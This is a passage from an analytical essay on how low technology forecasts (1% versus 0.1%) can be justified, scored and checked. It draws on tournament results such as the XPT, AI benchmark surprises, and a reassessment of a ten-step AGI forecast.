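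The remaining source of support is a long record of failure in comparable cases. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would produce so unbroken a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a simple upper bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3:

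p < 3 / n

| Comparable attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Laplace's estimate for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The last column is lower because it gives an estimate of the rate, while the bound is the highest rate that is plausible given the record. Under Laplace's rule, about 1,000 failures would be enough for an estimate of 0.1%, but further cases could easily raise it.

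Hardly any technology forecaster has 300 comparable cases, let alone 3,000. Kahn and Wiener's list had 100 innovations, and Davidson found 11 scientific fields to compare with AI. By contrast, a very low probability of being killed by lightning is believable because the records cover hundreds of millions of people. The cases must also be independent. Three hundred start-ups that all failed because they lacked the same battery are closer to one case than to 300.

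One advantage of splitting a technology into steps is that a forecaster needs fewer cases to justify 0.1%. Suppose three steps are necessary, and for each she has 30 comparable attempts without a success. Each record puts an upper bound of 10% on its step, and the three bounds multiply to 0.1%. This takes 90 cases, instead of the 3,000 she would need without splitting the technology into steps. However, the second and third records must come from attempts in which the earlier steps had already succeeded, as they do in drug trials.

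### Why track records seldom settle it

In principle, results should show whether someone's forecasts of 0.1% are better than someone else's 1%. In practice the usual scoring rules barely register the difference. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Written as penalties, with lower numbers being better, they look like this:

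| Penalty | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event does not happen | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, event happens | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Logarithmic, event does not happen | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 4.6 | 6.9 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules are both proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. But if the true probability is 0.1%, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the expected Brier penalty by only 0.00008 per question and the expected logarithmic penalty by only 0.007.

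Under the logarithmic rule, guessing too low is also worse than guessing too high. If the truth is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% loses 0.014 per question, twice as much as she would lose by saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%. Under the Brier rule, she would lose the same amount in both cases.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended logarithmic scoring for rare events partly because of its extreme penalties. A forecaster who declares an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens, and no later forecasts can make up for it. Under the Brier rule, she gets the maximum penalty on that question, but it is finite, so she can still recover.

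To see how long a fair test would take, suppose two people forecast 330 independent events, one giving each event a 1% chance and the other 0.1%. If none of the events happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 20 to 1, which most people would find convincing. But her total Brier score is only 0.033 better. The first forecaster could make up that difference on a single other question by saying 54% instead of 50% for something that then happened.

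If exactly one of the 330 events happens, the evidence for 0.1% over 1% falls to about 2 to 1. Even if 0.1% is exactly right, there is a 28% chance that at least one of them will happen. A forecaster of new technologies would also wait decades for 330 such questions to resolve.

Superforecasters' records don't help in choosing between 0.1% and 1%. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, the tournaments that identified superforecasters deliberately used questions whose answers experts put between 10% and 90%, because easier questions would not have separated good forecasters from bad ones. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) likewise treats forecasters as demonstrably useful for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%, and says the usual scores don't penalize people enough for ignoring rarer events.

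A good record on moderate probabilities doesn't guarantee skill at low ones, though it might be a sign of it. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for caution, based on forecasts that give a probability to every possible amount of something, such as rainfall. It shows that such a forecast can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about the extremes. It also extends an earlier proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong chances of extreme values. Yes-or-no questions are simpler, because enough of them will eventually expose a wrong probability, but most people will never answer even 330 at this level.

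There are also few published calibration data near 1%. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) checked the platform's better forecasters on its first 48 resolved questions and found them well calibrated at low probabilities but overconfident at high ones. Metaculus suggested that people overlook many of the ways a likely event can fail to happen, whereas an unlikely event can usually happen in only a few ways. The lowest group, however, covered forecasts from 1% to 5%. The sample is also smaller than the thousands of forecasts suggest, because all forecasts on the same question share one outcome. Even if all 48 questions had been in the lowest group and none of the events had happened, the upper bound on the rate of such events would have been 6%.

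Platforms also limit how low a forecast can go. A site that uses logarithmic scoring has to forbid forecasts of zero, because anyone who gave zero to an event that then happened would receive an infinite penalty. By 2024 Metaculus accepted forecasts as low as 0.1%, so a person who believed the probability was 0.01% had to enter at least ten times that. Betting markets that price $1 contracts in whole cents have no prices for probabilities between zero and 1%.

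Distant deadlines make market prices even less informative. A trader who thinks the true chance is 0.1% could sell a contract at one cent and expect to make 0.9 cents, but she would have to set aside 99 cents until the question resolved. If that took ten years, she would earn less than 0.1% a year, which is less than a typical savings account pays. She therefore has no reason to push the price down, and a contract on a technology arriving by 2040 could trade at 1% even if most traders believed the chance was 0.1%.

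Forecasters who spread probability too widely sometimes benefit by luck. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) examined six questions about the outbreak. The platform did not let participants give zero probability to any range of outcomes, and they gave some probability to nearly impossible ones. Having to enter answers on a logarithmic scale also made their forecasts very wide. This "saved" some of the forecasts, because the true numbers were much larger than the values people had thought most likely. A forecaster who had cut the unlikely outcomes to 0.1% would have done worse, despite seeming more precise.

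### How the format of a question changes small answers

The public survey that accompanied the XPT provides troubling evidence about low forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked several hundred people to give their forecasts as percentages. The median forecast was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so they did not look odd.

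The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them up to ten events with known probabilities, including a coin flip and death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than in the first format. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

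The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. In follow-up work, the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number still on it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. If the second explanation is right, they are using numbers to express an attitude, and their choice between 1% and 0.1% depends on which numbers they happen to see.

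Karger's other example was Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist, then gave about 15%.

Comparison with a known figure can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger himself said that one success proves little, and Rodriguez knew enough about allergies to reason from lightning to stings. Nobody has a similar known figure for a fusion reactor or a cheap feed for animal cells.

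It is unclear whether trained forecasters are equally sensitive. At the time of Karger's interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the format on superforecasters or experts. Participants in the XPT did disagree enormously about small probabilities. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the 95th and 5th percentile forecasts for four categories of extinction risk. The higher forecast was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the lower one, even after excluding people who had entered zero, most of whom were superforecasters. The choice of pooling method changed the result by a factor of 12 to 179, which is more than the tenfold gap between 1% and 0.1%.

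According to Karger and colleagues, people ignore tiny probabilities until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. One of several proposed remedies is to fix the probability and let the forecaster choose the outcome. For a technology, the forecaster would name the years by which its chance of arriving reaches 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If the technology requires solving three problems that people can work on in parallel, each with a hazard rate of 5% a year from the start of 2027, the answers are early 2029, late 2031 and 2039. Many people would find it easier to debate these dates than decimal probabilities.

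The same authors wanted people to practise in simulated worlds, where the organisers know the true probabilities. They also wanted people to use conditional trees so that they would not move to very small numbers too quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute later used such trees for a different purpose, to find informative questions.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) described the institute's plans to test whether top forecasters can give consistent answers about very rare events, and whether comparisons with known risks help. A reader suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then narrowing it down. A year later, Karger reported early results from a large experiment led by his co-author Pavel Atanasov. Some ways of asking produced more accurate low forecasts, but only a few hundred people had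 taken part, and Karger didn't know whether the finding would last.

### The dispute over extreme probabilities

Many forecasters therefore conclude that a probability as low as 0.1% is rarely justified. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a thousand events a 0.1% chance each, about one of them should happen. Kahn and Wiener's main predictions came true only about half as often as they expected, which shows that informed people can be far too confident even when they claim much less certainty than odds of 999 to 1. But their errors were about inventions that never came, so they aren't evidence that people who doubt such inventions are equally overconfident.

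In an appendix to their essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that a forecast of 0.4% need not be overconfident. If someone divides the future finely enough, most of the pieces must have very low probabilities. For example, Beckstead's own 20% forecast covers about 240 months, so he gives AGI less than 0.1% in an average month, which nobody would call overconfident.

The reply is right that a small probability is not suspicious in itself, but it is less convincing for the question Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were answering. AGI arriving in March 2034 is a narrow outcome. AGI arriving at any time before 2043 is narrow only if the ten steps are separate conditions that all have to hold. A critic who believes that one development, such as AI that speeds up research, could satisfy most of them will see a much broader outcome than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do. Judging whether 0.4% is overconfident therefore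 requires examining the steps and how strongly they depend on one another.

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare and extreme events, made a harsher attack. In a 2022 paper, he and his colleagues called superforecasting research a "masquerade". As Tetlock and colleagues summarise the charge, the researchers were assessing extreme risks with sports-like tournaments instead of extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of very large values. On this view, a modest gain in accuracy on next year's temperature is worthless to someone who misses a 1 in 10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree rise.

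Tetlock and his co-authors answered that the research never had that aim. An intelligence agency wanted better forecasts of near-term events, and the project supplied them, with average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. But they conceded that they expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, that neither side knows how quickly, and that no one had tested superforecasters on rare events. According to them, opponents of the whole approach also say it could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such events.

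Their reply roughly illustrates the problem by imagining forecasters who raise an alarm whenever an event looks likely enough. To catch 84% of the events that happen, superforecasters would also raise false alarms for about 50% of those that don't, and ordinary forecasters for 67%. The superforecasters' lower false alarm rate is a useful improvement when half of the events happen. If only one in a thousand does, they would raise about 500 false alarms for each event that happens, and they might still miss it.

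For technology forecasts, Taleb's criticism is more persuasive than his alternative, extreme value theory. He is right that a good record on questions between 10% and 90% does not show that a forecaster's 0.1% estimates are accurate, and his opponents largely agree. But extreme value theory needs a series of measurements, such as the yearly heights of a river used to project a record flood, and no such series exists for a problem that will either be solved or not.

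Tetlock and colleagues also point out that refusing to estimate small probabilities doesn't remove them from decisions. People who want precautions against only some dangers have to decide which are too improbable to worry about. Taleb's side accepts that there are "frivolous risk claims", and identifying them requires some judgement of how likely they are.

### When the tenfold difference changes a decision

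For most purposes, the choice between 1% and 0.1% makes no difference. A livestock farmer considering a new barn should build it whether the chance that cheap cultured meat ruins him within ten years is 1% or 0.1%. An investor whose stake would grow fiftyfold if a technology arrived would break even on average at a probability of 2%, so she should not invest at either 1% or 0.1%.

The difference between 0.1% and 1% matters when a decision's break-even probability lies between them. Suppose a bank could spend $10 million now on new encryption and would avoid a $5 billion loss if a quantum computer broke its current encryption by 2030. The spending breaks even at a probability of 0.2%. At 1% the expected benefit is $50 million, five times the cost, and at 0.1% it is $5 million, half the cost. In this case the forecaster should work hard to decide between 1% and 0.1%, and the bank should ask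 what would happen if her argument turned out to be flawed.

A funder with many long shots will also notice the difference between 1% and 0.1%. With 500 independent projects that each have a 1% chance, it can expect five successes and is almost certain to get at least one. If each has a 0.1% chance, the probability that all of them fail is 61%.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* warns that decision-makers who hear 3% may assume the event will not happen, and may take more risks as a result. If they ignore anything below 1%, a forecaster who believes 0.5% may be tempted to say 1% to get their attention. Karger and colleagues reject this because people who catch a forecaster inflating her numbers will stop trusting her. They want forecasters to report what they believe and explain to decision-makers why a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention.

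Some advocates of precaution would instead account for the doubt when making the decision. As Morris explains in the institute's plans, they argue that if forecasters can't tell a 0.001% danger from one a thousand times smaller, society should treat both as 0.001%. The reader who suggested asking for orders of magnitude objected that most of the errors are probably overestimates, because people seldom think about one-in-a-hundred-million events and are more likely to overstate such a chance than to understate a larger one. The public survey is consistent with that objection but can't confirm it, because nobody knows the true risk of extinction.

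A new warning can matter more than a long effort to refine the starting number. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Stockpiles and tests that look wasteful at 1% can look cheap at 10%. Similarly, if a laboratory reports that it has solved two of the three remaining problems for a technology that a government fears or wants, officials should raise their forecasts sharply whether they started at 0.1% or 1%. The bank with the old encryption should probably start replacing it then.

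## How low forecasts for new technologies have turned out

The best evidence from scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. All 38 were short-range questions about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

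Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

Individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no judgement: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

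Someone who gives every dramatic change a low probability would therefore have done well on many of these questions, but badly on those about AI.

### Four surprises in AI and two in climate technology

Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

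| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Much the same progress in language models led to all four results, so the low forecasts are closer to one large mistake about the speed of AI than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

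All four questions also concerned a single capability. A model could do well at the olympiad without anyone first solving a list of unrelated problems, so forecasters did not have to multiply many probabilities together. The results test whether people were too cautious about how fast one line of work would move. They are relevant to multi-step forecasts only indirectly, in that someone who underestimates the speed of a field will probably set the probability of every step in that field too low.

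On the climate questions, by contrast, forecasters overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide straight from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

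The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which helps explain why neither group was more accurate overall. The same people, in the same months, underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in industrial plants, which is a reason not to raise every low technology forecast because of the AI results.

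### Other forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters had underestimated language models before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a contest, also using MATH, that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. The results fell in what Steinhardt called "the far right tail" of the forecasts, meaning people had thought scores that high very unlikely. Forecasters at the company Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd came closest.

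The LEAP panel made a similar mistake at the end of 2025 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. These figures are expected scores, not probabilities. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. The institute concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating AI progress by a lot.

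The percentages make the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because that quarter's set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number that any AI had solved. Still, a model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 only about one time in 20. The institute's conclusion looks right, though one small test isn't enough to determine how large the underestimate was.

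Not every group has forecast too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a survey in which 413 people forecast AI developments during 2025. Their median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Some of the project's staff expected faster progress on two of the benchmarks than occurred. The survey's respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, since their median date for machines that beat humans at every cognitive task was 2030. They also forecast only a year ahead, which is much easier than the three years of the XPT.

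Nate Silver, whose six-stage forecast had failed to anticipate Donald Trump's nomination, predicted in 2025 that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports his prediction and that of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two years. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own test. De Neufville (2026) describes the announcement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and admits that he has changed his mind. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

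By September an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs had finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Professionals may still have a slight edge. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professionals outscored a team of the best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. On any of these tests, Cowen was much closer than Silver. But this question, too, was about a single capability, and Silver gave a range of years instead of a probability.

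So far, accuracy on questions like these hasn't shown whom to trust about 2040. In the XPT, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's beliefs about the risks of the coming century. In the 2025 survey, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

### Low forecasts that held

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who co-wrote the AGI forecast, has published a few sceptical predictions. In 2016, when several large car companies were promising self-driving cars by 2021, he wrote that Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within a limited area, would not be on the market or near it by then. He counts this as a success, which is slightly generous because Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. But the car companies missed their dates, and one local taxi service was much less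 than they had promised.

His prediction about the Hyperloop, a 2013 proposal to send passengers through tubes at very high speed, held up better. He wrote that year that the technical plan would not work. The plan combined three elements: pods floating on a cushion of air, overland vacuum tubes, and routes along existing strips of land such as motorway verges. By his account, every Hyperloop company later abandoned all three, and most development has stopped. He predicted that one design would fail, which is safer than predicting that nobody will find another way to do the same job.

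In the 2023 debate about the ten steps, a commenter who thought existing methods would produce AGI if given enough computing power gave GPT-5 only about a 2% chance of being AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it could not do the work of most people. This is one of the more useful low forecasts because it shows that someone can have high hopes for a technology over twenty years and still give its next version a very low probability of success.

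AI progress can also be slower than experts expect. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI experts about when machines would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that they were 90% sure AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by a date that had passed when the article was written, but AI had not yet done so. This was the only milestone to fall outside their 90% range, although the article later questions how impressive that record was.

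In 2017 Elon Musk said that SpaceX hoped to send people to Mars in 2024, but by late 2026 nobody had gone. That outcome is consistent with both a 1% and a 10% forecast for Musk's date. Cases like this show that technologies arrive later than promised, but not how low a sceptic's forecast should have been.

A scored record on many technology questions would be better for that. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the AGI forecast, has one from SciCast, an online tournament for forecasting science and technology. He finished 15th of about 10,000 people, won roughly $2,500, and came fourth in a separate SciCast contest for conditional forecasts. The conditional contest is more relevant because the AGI forecast depends on conditional probabilities.

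Paul Christiano found the ten-step method "crazy" on its face, but thought evidence that it worked in practice would outweigh his objections. He asked what the SciCast questions had been, and Sanders recalled several, including the highest efficiency reported for a new type of solar cell by a given date, whether Amazon would offer drone delivery by a given date, and how far a paralysed person in a robotic suit would kick the ball at the opening of the 2014 World Cup. Most of the questions had horizons of months to years.

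Those questions are closer to technology forecasting than anything in the geopolitical tournaments. But most of Sanders's examples were about a single quantity or event, and none required solving several open problems within twenty years. Sanders advised against putting much weight on his results, which he attributed to common sense, time and luck. He thought they reflected a decent sense of what is 3% likely and what is 30% likely. His AGI forecast of 0.4% is far below that range.

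### The ten steps in late 2026

Nobody can score the 0.4% forecast for AGI yet, because its deadline is more than sixteen years away. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require far more than "merely massive progress in AI", so a series of very impressive systems would not refute their forecast. People can already ask whether events since June 2023 should have changed the probabilities of individual steps.

The evidence on algorithms is clearly favourable. It includes the mathematics and programming results, and also the AI Futures Project's revision of its forecasts in April 2026. The project relies on a measure of the length of task that an AI model can complete, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Two of the project's forecasters had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now think it doubles about every four months. They also brought forward the date when they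 expect an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original 60% estimate already allowed for rapid progress, but 80% or 90% would now be easier to defend than it was in 2023.

The learning speed step is whether AI can learn nearly every job in the time available, and the recent evidence on this is weaker than it seems. Christiano had argued that AI could learn fast enough by practising in parallel. If an AI needs 10,000 successive rounds of practice at an hour-long task, with a vast number of copies practising in each round, it will finish in a little over a year.

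Sanders answered that copies help only if a computer can simulate the task and easily grade the result, as it can for the board game Go. Neither was true of self-driving cars, so their makers had to send fleets onto real roads. In a later comment, Sanders attributed the delay to the repeated cycle of trying something in the world, collecting data and retraining. AI has surprised forecasters most in mathematics and programming, but a computer can often check the answers in those subjects, so this progress does little to weaken his argument.

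Algorithms that arrive in 2030 instead of 2038 would also help with learning, because they would leave about twelve years for training instead of the four that worried Sanders. So a forecaster who raises the probability of the algorithms step because progress is fast should raise the probability of the learning step as well. If she moves the first from 60% to 90% and the second from 40% to 80%, her forecast for AGI rises from 0.4% to 1.2%.

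**Running costs.** Falling prices for work that AI already does favour a figure higher than 16%. Sanders also conceded in 2023 that he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower the estimate of the brain's computing power a bit, and that lowering it by a factor of ten to a hundred would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That change alone would put the AGI forecast between about 0.65% and 0.9%.

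**Robots.** None of the four AI surprises in the XPT involved a machine doing physical work. The closest scored evidence comes from the climate technology, where building and running equipment took longer than forecasters expected. As Sanders pointed out, remotely operated robots are scarce. If robots were good enough, businesses could profit from hiring people to control them long before AGI existed, so a boom in such robots would be a reason to raise the 60%.

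80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a finding by Epoch AI, a group that tracks the industry, that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is more than a threefold increase each year. Electricity is growing much more slowly. The world's largest data centres had a capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024, and the median LEAP expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which is growth of about 17% a year.

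Part of the difference arises because each new generation of chips does more calculations per watt and large data centres also run ordinary computing. The seven-month doubling can't continue to the deadline, since it would multiply today's capacity more than a hundred million times. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a world on its way to AGI to build much faster than the world of 2023, and the current doubling rate fits the early years of such a world. It supports a figure somewhat above 46%, though the size of the increase depends on how much computation AGI needs, which is as uncertain as before.

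**Regulation and conflict.** By late 2026 there had been no Chinese invasion of Taiwan, severe depression or engineered pandemic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's original probabilities of avoiding derailment by war, pandemics and depressions multiply to about 60%. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, the years since 2023 without such an event would raise this to about 65%. But they expected war and regulation to become more likely as AGI came close, so most of the danger they foresaw still lies ahead. Rules on data centres are already being debated. One question in the 2026 Metaculus Cup was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict their construction. Such restrictions would also affect the supply of computing power.

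The evidence raises the probability of several steps and does not clearly lower any. The probabilities of the software steps have risen most, but the benchmark results are weak evidence about the remaining obstacles, such as robots, factories and real-world training. A critic who thinks AI will soon speed up its own development would say that progress in software will bring progress on these too, and the years since 2023 have not settled that disagreement.

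In the discussion after the essay, Sanders gave a rough guess of 3% for 2053, because there would be ten more years to build factories, improve algorithms and recover from setbacks. He left the 0.4% for 2043 unchanged. He pictured the probability over time as an S-shaped curve that starts very flat, and thought the first twenty years might come before the steep part. The probability would follow this pattern if several breakthroughs were still missing.

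### Which forecasts people remember

Most people judge how low forecasts turn out from anecdotes. These favour forecasts that proved wrong, because people rarely dwell on sceptical remarks that proved correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, recalls in *On being wrong about AI* that he doubled down on a dismissive statement about AI in front of an incredulous Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says that he goes over the mistake every day.

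In partial defence of his forecast, Aaronson recalls that Yudkowsky expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Aaronson doubted that anyone would, and nobody did. AI advanced anyway because researchers made neural networks larger and the results kept improving, which neither man had foreseen. A forecast that includes a breakthrough can therefore be wrong about the outcome even when it is right to doubt the breakthrough, because the breakthrough may turn out to be unnecessary.

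Lists of overly optimistic predictions have the opposite bias. Cuth (2026), in *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly*, lists confident technology predictions made since 1940 that specified a date, most of which did not come true on time. He picked them by hand, so the list can't show how often such predictions fail. Similarly, Allyn-Feuer's successful predictions can't show how often he is right. He presented them as part of his credentials and acknowledged that other predictions of his had done less well.

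Selective memory can make well-calibrated forecasts look much too low. Suppose well-calibrated forecasters give 2,000 technologies a 1% chance each, and 20 of them arrive. If people remember all 20 but only one in a hundred of the 1,980 that did not arrive, they will remember about 40 forecasts, and technologies given a 1% chance will seem to arrive about half the time.

Results from complete sets of questions are less dramatic. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes 1,499 questions that AI systems wrote and later resolved. Only 29% resolved yes, about the same share as on Metaculus. Most events that people think worth asking about do not happen by the question's deadline. An expert who rechecked 100 of the answers found one wrong "yes" and one wrong "no". Errors at that rate would be harmless in a study of 30% forecasts, but in a study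 of 0.1% forecasts they would far outnumber the events expected to happen.

Even a complete set of resolved questions may be too small to show whether forecasts are well calibrated. Metaculus analysed all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, which had drawn over 10,000 forecasts from more than 2,000 users. The crowd's Brier score was 0.207 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. But if about 30% of these questions resolved yes, as on the rest of the site, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21. Metaculus also calculated that a perfectly calibrated crowd would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions were too few to show whether the crowd was well calibrated overall, let alone in its forecasts of 1%.

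A single surprise is weaker evidence that a forecaster is careless if a critic searched for it than if someone chose the forecast in advance. Suppose events given a 1% chance happen 1% of the time for a careful forecaster and 10% of the time for a careless one. If someone picks one of these forecasts in advance, the event is 10 times as likely to happen if the forecaster is careless. If a critic instead searches through a hundred of the forecasts for one that went wrong, the critic will almost certainly find one if the forecaster is careless, but has a 63% chance of finding one even if the forecaster is careful. Finding an example is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the forecaster is careless.

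The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 pass this test, because the organisers chose them eight years ahead. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the superforecasters' 1% for AGI by 2030 with the 31% that Samotsvety, a group of highly ranked forecasters, gave a few months later. The two groups used different definitions of AGI, but suppose they had forecast the same event. AGI arriving by 2030 would then favour Samotsvety by 31 to 1, while its not arriving would favour the superforecasters by only 1.4 to 1. It would take about ten such results to build an equally strong case for the superforecasters.
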